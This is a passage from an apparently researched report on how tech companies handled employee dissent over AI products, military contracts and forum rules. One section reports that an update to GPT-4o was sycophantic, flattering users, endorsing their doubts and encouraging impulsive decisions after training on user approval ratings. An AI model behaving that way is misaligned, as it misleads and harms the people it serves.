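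Whether the deletions were censorship depends on the content of the posts. The 2019 rules let moderators remove attacks on individuals but leave staff free to debate what the company does. Staff can therefore use a meme to ask why Google supplies ICE, unless moderators class immigration enforcement as politics. Alex expected them to do that, and he insisted the campaign was "a labor issue and an ethics concern".

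Employees have continued to criticize Google's own products with much less trouble. One told 404 Media that colleagues posted dozens of new memes a week mocking the company's AI tools. A spokesperson replied that Google encourages its engineers to "vigorously test and critique" internal tools. Google can use complaints about a faulty coding assistant to fix it, but it could satisfy employees who post memes about ICE only by giving up the agency as a customer.

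### How well management's reasons hold up

Harassment is the best-supported reason for the restrictions, because employees on several sides of the arguments complained of it. It justifies deleting insults and removing the thumbs-down, but it doesn't explain why questions at TGIF had to stick to the agenda.

Distraction is also a plausible reason for the restrictions. More than 4,000 employees liked a post joking that the five minutes its author spent on Memegen before starting work were the best two hours of the day. But Google has not published an estimate of the time lost, and the weekly meeting is difficult to describe as an interruption by staff because executives hosted it.

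The changes did not stop leaks. Someone gave The Verge a copy of Pichai's email about leaking on the day he sent it, and memes were still reaching reporters in 2026. Smaller forums may encourage leaks, because employees who can't get an answer inside the company have more reason to look for one outside. But nobody knows how many leaks there would have been if TGIF had stayed the same.

Of the reasons executives gave for restricting debate, scale is the hardest to dismiss. No chief executive can have an open conversation with 180,000 people, and a meeting has time for only about ten of the thousands of questions they might ask, so there has to be some way to choose. Google's Dory system let staff vote on questions exactly as their colleagues had written them. Google replaced it with methods that shifted the choice from staff to executives who set the agenda and software that rewrites the questions.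 The executives' reasons were probably real, but when a problem had several possible solutions, they tended to pick one that also made dissent less visible.

### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of April 2024

Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. Staff in a group called No Tech for Apartheid wanted Google to drop it. They raised the matter with executives, spoke at town halls and set up tables with flyers. MPR News (2024) quoted a dismissed worker who said that Google was "not allowing for any kind of worker dissent" about the project.

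On 16 April 2024 the group held sit-ins and protests at offices in New York, Silicon Valley and Seattle. More than 100 people took part, and police arrested nine. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and roughly 20 more soon afterwards. The dismissed workers called it retaliation, and their group said that some of them had not joined the sit-ins. Google replied that every one of them had been personally involved in disruptive activity inside its buildings. Pichai told staff that week that the company was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues, which Royle (2024) summarised as an order to leave political opinions at home.

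Most employers would discipline people who occupied an office and refused to leave, so the first dismissals reveal little about how Google treats ordinary criticism. The events before the sit-ins are more informative, because the Nimbus campaigners had first tried several quieter methods. That fits the pattern Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found. If forum restrictions persuade employees that asking questions is pointless, a few will take bigger risks and many more will give up.

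The protest did not change Google's decision, so Nimbus counts as "no change" on the outcome scale. Google fired about 50 people, or 0.03 per cent of its workforce. Resignations had put pressure on the company in 2018, but in 2024 Google chose who left, and the remaining employees learned that they could lose their jobs for joining a sit-in.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military in 2025

Microsoft dismissed protesters too, but it also withdrew some services from a military customer. Employees had campaigned since 2023 against the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud, and in May 2024 they launched a petition to end the contracts. They made no progress for over a year. In May 2025, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers.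 The Verge reported that month that Microsoft was blocking internal emails containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza". The company said it was trying to reduce mass political emails to people who had not asked for them.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Within ten days Microsoft commissioned an outside review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

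The Guardian gave Microsoft information that the company did not have or had not looked for. Smith thanked the newspaper and said its sources knew things Microsoft could not check without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. The petitioners wanted Microsoft to stop supplying an army because of how it was fighting a war, and executives could argue about that indefinitely. The Guardian instead described mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's own terms of service already prohibited. Google's privacy reviewers had a similar advantage in their dispute with Dragonfly's managers.

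Staff contributed more through leaks than through the protests. The Guardian's story drew on internal Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and in Israeli intelligence. Protesters occupied Smith's office on 26 August, and Microsoft dismissed four employees over that week's demonstrations. But the outside review was already under way, so the occupation can't have caused it. The longer campaign may have made people more willing to risk leaking and made it harder for Microsoft to bury the findings.

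The result counts as "altered" on the outcome scale because staff had asked Microsoft to end its work for the Israeli military and it ended only a small part. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data elsewhere within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance may have continued much as before.

Google may have had less freedom than Microsoft to act on employees' objections, so the companies' different responses may not show which was more willing to listen. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon to cut off Israeli agencies, even for breaking the companies' terms of service. If so, Google had agreed three years before the sit-ins to give up the remedy that Microsoft used.

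### What US labour law protects

The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private employer can generally punish speech it dislikes. Angela told Hendrix that she was exercising her First Amendment rights, which is a common misunderstanding. The most important protection here is the National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private-sector employees but not managers. It protects workers, with or without a union, who act together for "mutual aid or protection".

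Workers can take their case to a legislature or the press and keep their labor-law protection, but only if their advocacy is linked to "a specifically identified employment concern", according to an official opinion quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *Does Labor Law Protect Employees Engaged in Political or Social Advocacy*. A group of engineers has strong protection if they object to unpaid weekend work on a military project, but much weaker protection if they object because the project may kill people.

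The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, has considered this boundary at Google several times. One case began when an engineer and like-minded colleagues complained on an internal platform about the company's diversity policies and asked what they were allowed to say. Google gave the engineer a final written warning. The agency's lawyers concluded in 2016 that the posts were protected and the warning unlawful, in advice published as NLRB's *Google, Inc* (2020). Google asked them to reconsider, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. The company settled in September 2019, weeks after it issued the new discussion rules, and agreed to post a notice telling staff they were free to discuss workplace issues.

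Lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board advised in January 2018 that James Damore's complaint against Google had no merit. Part of his memo was protected, but they concluded that Google had dismissed him only for the unprotected part, as NT Lakis' *NLRB Advice Memo Concludes NLRB Complaint by Author of Controversial Google Memo* explains. An employee who complains about working conditions can therefore still be dismissed for unprotected statements made alongside the complaint.

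The clearest legal guidance on protests against a customer comes from a case involving Microsoft. In 2024 the company dismissed two employees who had organised a protest over Gaza at its headquarters. One had been emailing senior executives and posting about the war on an internal platform since 2023, and Microsoft had disciplined that employee only for two offensive comments. In July 2026, lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) found that the protest "was not protected activity and, thus, the discharges were lawful" (NLRB, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190*, 2026). Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026) attributes the result to the weak connection between the protest and anyone's working conditions.

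Advice from the National Labor Relations Board's lawyers does not bind the board, though it often indicates how the board will rule. A lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* noted that cases about such protest depend on their specific facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently. For now the law is moving against employees. In March 2026 the board's lawyers advised that a worker lost protection by posting a password-protected link to an internal meeting, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins*. In September the board's Republican majority dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports. Both kinds of conduct are fairly common in disputes on internal forums.

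Workers dismissed over Nimbus filed a charge with the NLRB in New York on 29 April 2024. NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) accuses the company of retaliating against staff for acting together, and it was still open in May 2026. A second New York charge, NLRB's *Google/Alphabet* (2024), adds an allegation of coercive rules and was open in June 2026, though the public record does not connect it to Nimbus. The reasoning in the Microsoft case is a bad sign for the Nimbus workers because their main demand also concerned a customer.

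Even a strong complaint may be resolved too late to help a campaign. *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the NLRB is short of staff and has made complaints harder to file. If the Nimbus workers win, the board can order Google to reinstate them with back pay. But a dismissal frightens colleagues immediately, and an order several years later can't restore the signatures a petition lost in the meantime.

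Organisers also have a legal reason to choose their demands carefully. Alex listed four in the campaign over ICE. The first two were for Google to acknowledge the violence that workers faced and to protect everyone on its sites, including cafeteria and data centre staff, after reports that agents had tried to enter a Google building. These are recognisably about working conditions. The other two, a question session on the contracts and limits on how customers use Google's products, are closer to what Microsoft's protesters wanted. An employee whom Google punished for the petition would have a better case if she had campaigned for the first two demands, although the other two bear more directly on what the company deploys.

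## Remote work since 2020 and the ability to organise

The pandemic sent most technology staff home in spring 2020, a few months after Google had tightened its discussion rules and cut TGIF to once a month. Working from home may also have weakened open dissent, for three reasons. Staff at home have fewer contacts outside their own team, so they are less likely to hear about a contested project or find others who object to it. They trust colleagues less because they rarely meet them. They also have to organise by email and chat, which their employer can read, whereas people in an office can talk over lunch. If this is right, a company should face fewer and smaller protests when its staff work from home than when they work in the office.

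### Contacts between teams at Microsoft

The best evidence on contacts between employees comes from a study of Microsoft that Longqi Yang, David Holtz and nine colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022. They used anonymised records of the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 US employees from December 2019 to June 2020 (Holtz 2021, *The Effects of Remote Work*).

The researchers had to separate the effect of home working from the pandemic's other effects, such as closed schools. About 18 per cent of the staff had already worked from home, so the researchers attributed any change in those people's habits to the pandemic alone and subtracted it from the change among staff who had moved out of the office. For example, if office workers went from an average of 20 contacts in other teams to 17, while people already at home went from 20 to 19, the effect of switching to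 home working would be (17 − 20) − (19 − 20) = −2 contacts. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, and their habits had moved in parallel before the shift. The researchers also estimated the effect of having colleagues at home separately from the effect of being at home oneself.

The team's later article, *The Future of Information Work*, gives the main results:

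| Measure | Change due to remote work |
|---|---|
| Number of business groups in which a person had contacts | −7% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with those contacts | −26% |
| Number of ties bridging separate working groups | −9% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on bridging ties | −41% |
| Share of time spent with weak ties | −32% |

Business groups are Microsoft's formal divisions, while the researchers identified working groups by who worked with whom. Granovetter, who devised the threshold model, argued in 1973 that weak ties, the people one deals with only occasionally, are especially good sources of new information because close colleagues tend to know the same things. Holtz adds that staff made and dropped fewer contacts each month, which matters to an organiser who needs to meet new people.

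The number of bridging ties fell by 9 per cent in the study, while the time people spent on them fell by 41 per cent. The effect on dissent depends on how news travels. Suppose an engineer has 11 contacts in other teams, and each has a 5 per cent chance of telling her about a secret military contract, which gives her a 43 per cent chance of hearing about it. If she loses one contact, her chance falls to 40 per cent. If she keeps all 11 but spends 41 per cent less time with them, and they pass on news in proportion to that time, it falls to about 28 per cent. A post on a large mailing list, which is how many Google staff learned of Maven, would reach her in either case.

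The study did not measure dissent, such as signing petitions or asking executives hostile questions, or whether employees trusted one another. It also covers only the first months of full-time home working, and many companies have since moved to hybrid work. Journal of Management Studies' *Hybrid work isn't killing office relationships* argues that worry about losing touch can push hybrid staff to try harder to connect, so the early losses may have shrunk. The records also leave out corridor conversations, which would make the true loss larger, and messages on private apps, which would make it smaller.

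### Speaking up from a distance

Research on whether people speak up less when they work from home is limited, and the findings are mixed. *Employee voice behavior and perceived control*, a survey of staff at one local government in the Great Lakes region of the United States, found that speaking up did not change with the move to remote work. Because the survey covered only one local government, it is weak evidence about technology companies such as Google.

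Two companies report the opposite. HCAMag's *More workers are keeping mum* describes research by VitalSmarts, a training firm, in which employees were more than twice as likely to stay silent about problems with colleagues and managers when they worked remotely. Safecall, which runs reporting hotlines, states in *Who's least likely to speak up* that remote workers feel less confident about reporting misconduct. The results may be right, but both firms benefit if employers believe their staff are keeping quiet.

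The People Space's *Why hybrid work is silencing employee voice* suggests that remote staff might hold back from speaking up because they are physically apart and may feel less connected to colleagues, work in other time zones, use different digital tools, and find it hard to see where their work fits into the company. The last reason seems especially relevant to AI, because an engineer who can't see what her component is for has little reason to object to it.

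This research mainly concerns ordinary problems at work. An employee could be comfortable telling her manager on a video call about a bad process and still be afraid to sign a petition against a customer.

### What union organisers found

For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 people who had organised technology workers at 28 workplaces in the United States. Most wanted better pay, job security or fairer treatment, but many also objected to their employers' part in policing and war.

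Remote work had helped these organisers by letting them meet online without managers noticing. But they missed the casual conversations through which colleagues get to know one another. One thought people were less willing to strike alongside colleagues they weren't "shoulder-to-shoulder with on a daily basis". Another belonged to an organising committee spread across nearly twenty countries, and had come to trust its members deeply despite never having met two of them in person. Trust can evidently develop at a distance, though perhaps mainly among people who already spend a lot of time on a campaign together. It is harder for an organiser to win the trust of several hundred colleagues who have not joined.

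The interviews can't show how much remote work reduced organising. Sum and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and organisers' networks, so they heard from people who had tried to organise, not those who never started. They also had no comparable group of organisers who worked in offices.

European research is similarly mixed. In *Sowing the Seeds of Unionisation* (2023), Vandaele and Piasna argue that remote work has probably weakened connections between workers while giving them new ways to connect online. According to UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, Piasna later said that union membership among remote workers had risen since the pandemic. That counts against the idea that remote workers can't organise, but some of the rise may come from people who were already union members when they started working from home.

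Google staff launched the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, while most offices were closed. Coulter's *Google is reportedly monitoring staff emails for 'disruptive' language* reports that it had about 400 members at the start, a tiny proportion of Google's workforce. It was a minority union, which can collect dues and campaign but can't negotiate a contract. Still, its founders formed a union while working from home, which Google's activists had not done when they worked in the office.

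### Organising on systems the employer can read

Several of the people Sum and colleagues interviewed knew that managers were watching company chat for union activity. One described software that recorded "every keystroke you've ever entered" and worried that the company could search the records for the word "union". Organisers moved to private apps such as Signal and Discord, but some colleagues found these hard to use, and strict security rules made others feel that the organisers didn't trust them. Private groups also hid support for the union from colleagues outside them. One organiser had become more comfortable supporting the union after seeing colleagues do so on the company's Slack.

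An employer can also switch off its internal communication systems. During mass layoffs, one company closed its internal Slack for several weeks after learning of union activity. Organisers could no longer tell who still worked there, which they could have checked in an office by walking around.

In 2014 the NLRB ruled that staff could use work email to organise over their conditions. Google asked the board to abandon that rule in two briefs, the second filed weeks after a mass walkout in 2018, as OnLabor's *Google to NLRB Shut Down Employee Email Access* recounts. The board overturned the ruling in December 2019, a few months before home working made email and chat the main way for many staff to talk to each other.

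Monitoring is not limited to remote work, though. In 2025 the accounting firm PwC introduced a dashboard in Britain to track staff attendance, according to the Journal of Management Studies article. Remote work need not lead to heavy monitoring, either. O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic (2025) compared call centres in Canada, the United States and Germany, and found that strong collective representation of workers limited electronic monitoring and the use of discipline. Weak organisation among workers may therefore lead to surveillance as well as result from it.

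### The Facebook walkout of June 2020

Facebook's staff held a large protest within three months of leaving the office. In late May 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, the company left up a post in which President Trump appeared to threaten looters with violence. Twitter had put a warning on the same words. On 1 June, Facebook employees stopped work and set automatic email replies (Abril, 2020, *Facebook workers slam Mark Zuckerberg over Trump's inflammatory posts*). *Facebook Employees Stage Virtual Walkout to Protest Trump Posts* (The New York Times, 2020) reported that hundreds took part, and *Facebook staffers walk out saying Trump's posts should be reined in* (Culliford and Paul, 2020) reported that some senior managers joined them.

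The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took questions at a company-wide video meeting the next day and said he would not change his mind (Wagner and Frier, 2020, *Facebook's Zuckerberg defends his handling of Trump post to staff*). The case counts as "no change" on the outcome scale. It concerned moderation of one politician's posts, not an AI product, but it shows that working from home did not prevent a quick public protest.

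Remote work may have made the 2020 virtual walkout at Facebook easier to ignore. When about 20,000 Google employees walked out in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, news cameras could film the crowds. A virtual walkout produces no crowd, and a colleague may notice it only when an automatic reply arrives. Comparing the sizes of the two protests can't show the effect of remote work because their causes were so different. Facebook's staff could also rely on friendships they had made in the office before March 2020, which later recruits lacked.

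Employees kept arguing on Facebook's internal boards through the summer, and in September Zuckerberg announced that the company would move charged topics into separate, strongly moderated spaces. That same week, Google told its list owners to moderate more closely. Zuckerberg had earlier told staff that anyone who bullied colleagues into taking a position would lose their job, Axios' *Facebook's latest headache* (2020) reported. BSS's *Facebook moves to cool hot talk on worker message board* (2020), an AFP story, linked heavier use of internal message boards at technology companies to remote work. Working from home had apparently increased open argument, and the companies responded by restricting it.

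### Apple's Slack campaigns of 2021

Apple is the strongest counterexample, because its offices had long kept employees apart. Staff badges opened only certain doors, depending on which projects an employee knew about, and people had little chance to meet anyone outside their own team. Slack let them talk to the whole company, according to *Apple's fortress of secrecy is crumbling from the inside*, a Verge article republished by MyJoyOnline.

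In September 2020 Apple employees created a Slack channel to argue for more flexible working. It had about 2,800 members by the following summer, and 9to5Mac later put its membership at more than 7,000. In May 2021 women in another channel discovered that Apple had hired Antonio García Martínez, who had written a book with demeaning passages about women. They drafted a letter asking how he had come to be hired. Someone leaked it the next day, and Apple dismissed García Martínez within hours, although the letter had not asked for his dismissal.

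Other campaigns followed, mostly over working conditions such as pay, discrimination and the return to offices. Axios' *Apple's crumbling wall of silence* noted that staff also objected to a product decision, Apple's plan to scan iCloud photos for images of child sexual abuse. In August Apple delayed the return to offices until at least January 2022, but it cited rising Covid cases, so little credit for the delay can go to the campaign for flexible working.

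Apple then banned new Slack channels unrelated to its business, unless they belonged to an official club or diversity group. The rule blocked a channel on equal pay but did not affect existing ones about dogs and cats. Fortune (2021) reported that managers also told staff not to speak to Cher Scarlett, an engineer who had run a pay survey. Apple dismissed two other prominent critics, Ashley Gjøvik and Janneke Parrish, and said they had shared private information. Scarlett settled a complaint against the company and left in November, according to Fortune (2021).

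Apple had introduced Slack before the pandemic, although accounts of these campaigns often credit home working. NDTV reported that Slack became more popular for discussion while staff were at home. MacRumors' *Apple Employees Increasingly Content to Criticize the Company Amid Switch Remote Working* (2021) calls it a "virtual town square" and credits both Slack and home working. Slack might have had much the same effect with everyone in the office, though people who can talk in person need it less.

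### Learning, finding allies and acting

Remote work probably affects some stages of a protest more than others. Employees have to learn that a project exists before they can object to it, and the Microsoft results suggest that casual news spreads less easily between teams when people work from home. But even when offices were full, Maven went unexposed for five months and Dragonfly for about 18, and the methods that kept Dragonfly secret do not depend on where people work. Working from home also moves more discussion into email and chat, which creates more records for potential leakers to copy and investigators to trace.

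Staff who know about a project then need to find others who object. Working from home may well help with this if the company has open forums. Apple's employees found colleagues in distant departments with the same complaints, and could see from membership totals how many there were. Granovetter's model suggests that a visible count can draw in hesitant people who have never met, but this works only as long as management leaves the forums open.

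Remote work seems likely to hinder organising most when employees have to act together, and the effect should grow with the risk involved. Signing a petition at home takes a minute, but a strike requires confidence that colleagues will keep their word, which some organisers found hardest to build remotely. Sit-ins, such as those at Google in 2024 and Microsoft in 2025, require a physical workplace. Even low-risk recruitment can benefit from an office, as the flyers at Google did.

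### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Google began restricting discussion in August 2019, dismissed four employees that November and narrowed TGIF in early 2020, all before its staff began working from home. Any of these changes could also explain a later fall in dissent. Abdalla's count of protests reported at Google and Microsoft peaked in the late 2010s, which fits a cause that predates the pandemic.

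Layoffs make it harder to judge how remote work affected organising in the later years. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that after two rounds of layoffs, people feared they would be next. Frightened staff may keep quiet whether they work at home or in an office.

The return to offices doesn't provide a clean test either. An order to return is itself a grievance, so it can provoke protest that has nothing to do with seeing colleagues again. It can also drive out the people most willing to object. Some organisers saw these orders as a way to break unions and a pretext for further layoffs, since many employees couldn't rearrange their lives at short notice. Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim, in *Spatial Control, Precarity, and Union Resistance in Digital Remote Work*, found that workers' wish to stay at home gave North American call centres new forms of control over them. Employees who value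 working from home also risk losing that arrangement if they object.

A better test would compare teams within one company that returned to the office at different times, for reasons unrelated to dissent. Suppose repairs keep one building closed six months longer than another. Both groups have the same executives, forum rules and risk of layoffs, so researchers could compare changes in how soon people hear of contested projects, how many objectors they know outside their team, and whether they sign petitions or join strikes. They would also need to allow for contact between the groups, because someone at home might sign a petition that colleagues in the office had started. They could do this by estimating the effect of colleagues' location separately, as the Microsoft researchers did. Staff would need a guarantee that their employer could not see their answers.

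The evidence supports only part of the hypothesis. Home working reduced contact between teams at Microsoft and probably makes risky collective action harder, though the evidence for the second effect is mostly organisers' testimony. It does not seem to have reduced open dissent overall in 2020 and 2021, when staff at Facebook and Apple protested from home and argument on internal boards increased. Its effect since then is unknown. New forum rules and dismissals better explain any later decline, because they directly removed places to object or punished people for objecting. Home working may have made those measures more effective, since staff who never meet have fewer alternatives when a company closes a channel.

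## Objections to AI product launches, 2023 to 2026

Employees who object to a product launch more often want it delayed or made safer than cancelled, while those who object to a military customer usually want the company to end the contract. Companies should find it easier to slow a launch, since they don't give up the revenue permanently. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, executives at rival companies came to see each month of delay as helping their competitors.

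### Bard: six weeks from announcement to release

Google announced a chatbot, Meena, in 2020, well before ChatGPT, but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times story reprinted by Communications Today. In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Pichai then promised investors a release "very soon" and that Google announced Bard the following week, on 6 February 2023.

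An advertisement for Google's Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. At an event in Paris, a presenter had to abandon a demonstration because a phone was missing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $160 billion in market value, according to Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard*. One employee told Pichai on Memegen that the Bard launch and that winter's layoffs were "rushed, botched, and myopic", and many colleagues upvoted the post, according to Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023).

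These posts came after the announcement, so they couldn't have slowed it, and they weren't clearly about safety. In another popular meme, an employee complained that "rushing Bard to market in a panic" had confirmed investors' fears about Google. Someone could upvote that meme and still want the company to release a good chatbot as soon as possible.

Google had not yet released Bard, so staff still had time to object. At a company-wide meeting on 2 March 2023, executives took the questions that employees had voted to the top of Dory, an internal forum. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) reported the exchanges from a recording. One employee asked why a technology that was bad at facts should go first into search, which exists to find true information. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, answered, "Bard is not search." Another employee wrote that launching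 AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", and Pichai said he disagreed with the premise. When someone asked what had gone wrong with the launch, both men replied that Bard had not launched, and neither suggested that Google might delay it.

The most direct warnings became public in April 2023, in a Bloomberg story that drew on 18 current and former Google workers. Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard, Google's chatbot, was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. Shortly before the release, Google asked staff to test the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly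 led to a crash, and a third thought its scuba diving tips would probably kill or seriously injure someone.

More people saw that note than signed the petition against Maven, but viewing a post involves no commitment. Executives couldn't tell from the figure how many of the 7,000 viewers wanted a delay, let alone how many would have acted to get one.

Two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI Principles, made the same case through official channels and recommended in March that Google block the release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks to the analysis. She told Bloomberg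 that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, 43 days after announcing it. It said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. Long-running arguments over chatbots may well have encouraged that caution, but the March review can't have produced it. Bloomberg's sources said that Google's leaders had decided by December that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment, and Pichai used the word at the meeting on 2 March. The staff who wrote that Bard wasn't ready and the reviewers who agreed with them don't seem to have changed the launch date, so Bard counts as "no change" on the outcome scale.

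Google had asked all its employees to spend a few hours testing Bard and rewriting its wrong answers. An employee could correct the advice on landing a plane, and such corrections presumably improved the product, but she had no way to delay the launch, even with a long list of errors. Gennai likewise distinguished the reviewers' job of describing risks from the job of deciding what to do about them.

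Bard's reviewers had much weaker grounds for objecting than the privacy reviewers on Dragonfly, who had been able to point to a rule that engineers had broken. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were voluntary, and Gennai had suggested in December that a score of 80 or 85 per cent on "fairness", Google's measure of bias, might be enough for a launch. Staff responsible for the safety of new products said that managers had told them not to get in the way. Some concluded that speaking up was futile, the belief that Morrison's review links most closely to people no longer raising objections.

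Microsoft also overrode employees' warnings when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In 2022, ethicists and other employees had written in several documents that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In mid-March 2023, Microsoft laid off what remained of one of its main ethics teams, though its head of responsible AI said that hundreds of employees still worked on the subject. Microsoft and Google had quite different histories of staff protest, yet both overrode similar warnings within about six weeks of each other, which competition explains better than either company's attitude to dissent.

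### Copilot Designer: three months of private warnings

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. The product was already public, and Jones did not work on it. He found that innocuous prompts could produce violent or sexualised pictures, including some of teenagers with assault rifles, and he reported this to Microsoft that December.

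After Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, reported that Copilot Designer produced harmful images, Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model DALL-E 3 generated them. When he heard nothing back, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to US senators. On 6 March he sent letters to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and CNBC reported his findings the same day. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer from public use until it had better safeguards, and meanwhile to label the app as unsuitable for children.

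Microsoft said it had internal channels for such concerns and appreciated his testing. By 8 March, according to CNBC, the company had blocked several of the prompts in the story, including "pro choice", and had begun warning users that they could lose access for repeated violations. The result barely counts as "altered", because CNBC's reporters could still get bloody scenes by asking for a car accident.

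Jones spent about three months raising the problem inside the company with no visible result. Microsoft then blocked some prompts within two days of the publicity. It may have been working on fixes all along, but its choice of prompts makes it hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence. The fix also took very little effort, and it let Microsoft stop the embarrassing examples without accepting Jones's main point, that the product was not fit to be on sale.

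### Gemini's pictures of people: a pause without a staff campaign

On 1 February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Users soon found that it drew German soldiers from 1943 as people of several races and sometimes refused to draw white people. The pictures spread on social media, and many of the loudest critics were conservatives who saw political bias in them. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

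Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. Pichai told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures. Google began restoring the feature in late August, starting with paying subscribers.

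There is no good public evidence that employees had warned of this fault or influenced the pause, so this report does not attribute the pause to staff objections. The episode is useful mainly as a comparison with Bard. Competition with OpenAI had apparently made delaying Bard unthinkable, yet Google left out a popular feature for six months under the same pressure, so executives could tolerate a delay if the alternative was bad enough.

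### GPT-4o: testers felt that something was off

The best record of how a company weighs its employees' concerns is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reviews an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

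Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and safety. Expert testers also talked to it, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's. The automated results were generally good and these users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

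OpenAI put quantitative results ahead of its testers' concerns, a decision it called "the wrong call" in its review. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about another day.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. A model trained to please people would be likely to do well in the trial with real users, which also measured approval. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on user approval, so it deserved more weight than a handful of impressions normally would.

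The testers were giving feedback that OpenAI had asked for, not protesting, and nothing in the review suggests that they wanted the company to stop the launch. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for. Vague warnings like these are easy to override, and it would be unfair to say that the company ignored a clear one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is more critical and treats the testers' remarks and the missing test as signs that OpenAI released the update too early.

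OpenAI afterwards committed to treating faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good and the only evidence was people's judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. This counts as "new policy only" on the outcome scale, since the testers' doubts did not delay the update itself. Users deserve much of the credit for the policy, because their reaction proved the testers right. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI later held back a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its researchers had voiced.

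At about the same time, another group at OpenAI had trouble getting colleagues to listen. These safety researchers worked with a team at MIT on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. They thought ChatGPT should suggest a break during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the idea made no progress for months, until stories emerged of severe harm to some users.

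### The adult mode that OpenAI put off

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. A few hours before the announcement, the company had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) tasks the members with advising and asking questions but gives them no power to block a product.

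Altman defended the plan on grounds of freedom, writing that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". The company said it wanted to "treat adult users like adults". This argument is serious because erotic writing is legal and very popular, and a company that forbids it imposes its own taste on hundreds of millions of people. Most objections concerned children, emotional dependence and OpenAI's priorities rather than adults' freedom to read what they like.

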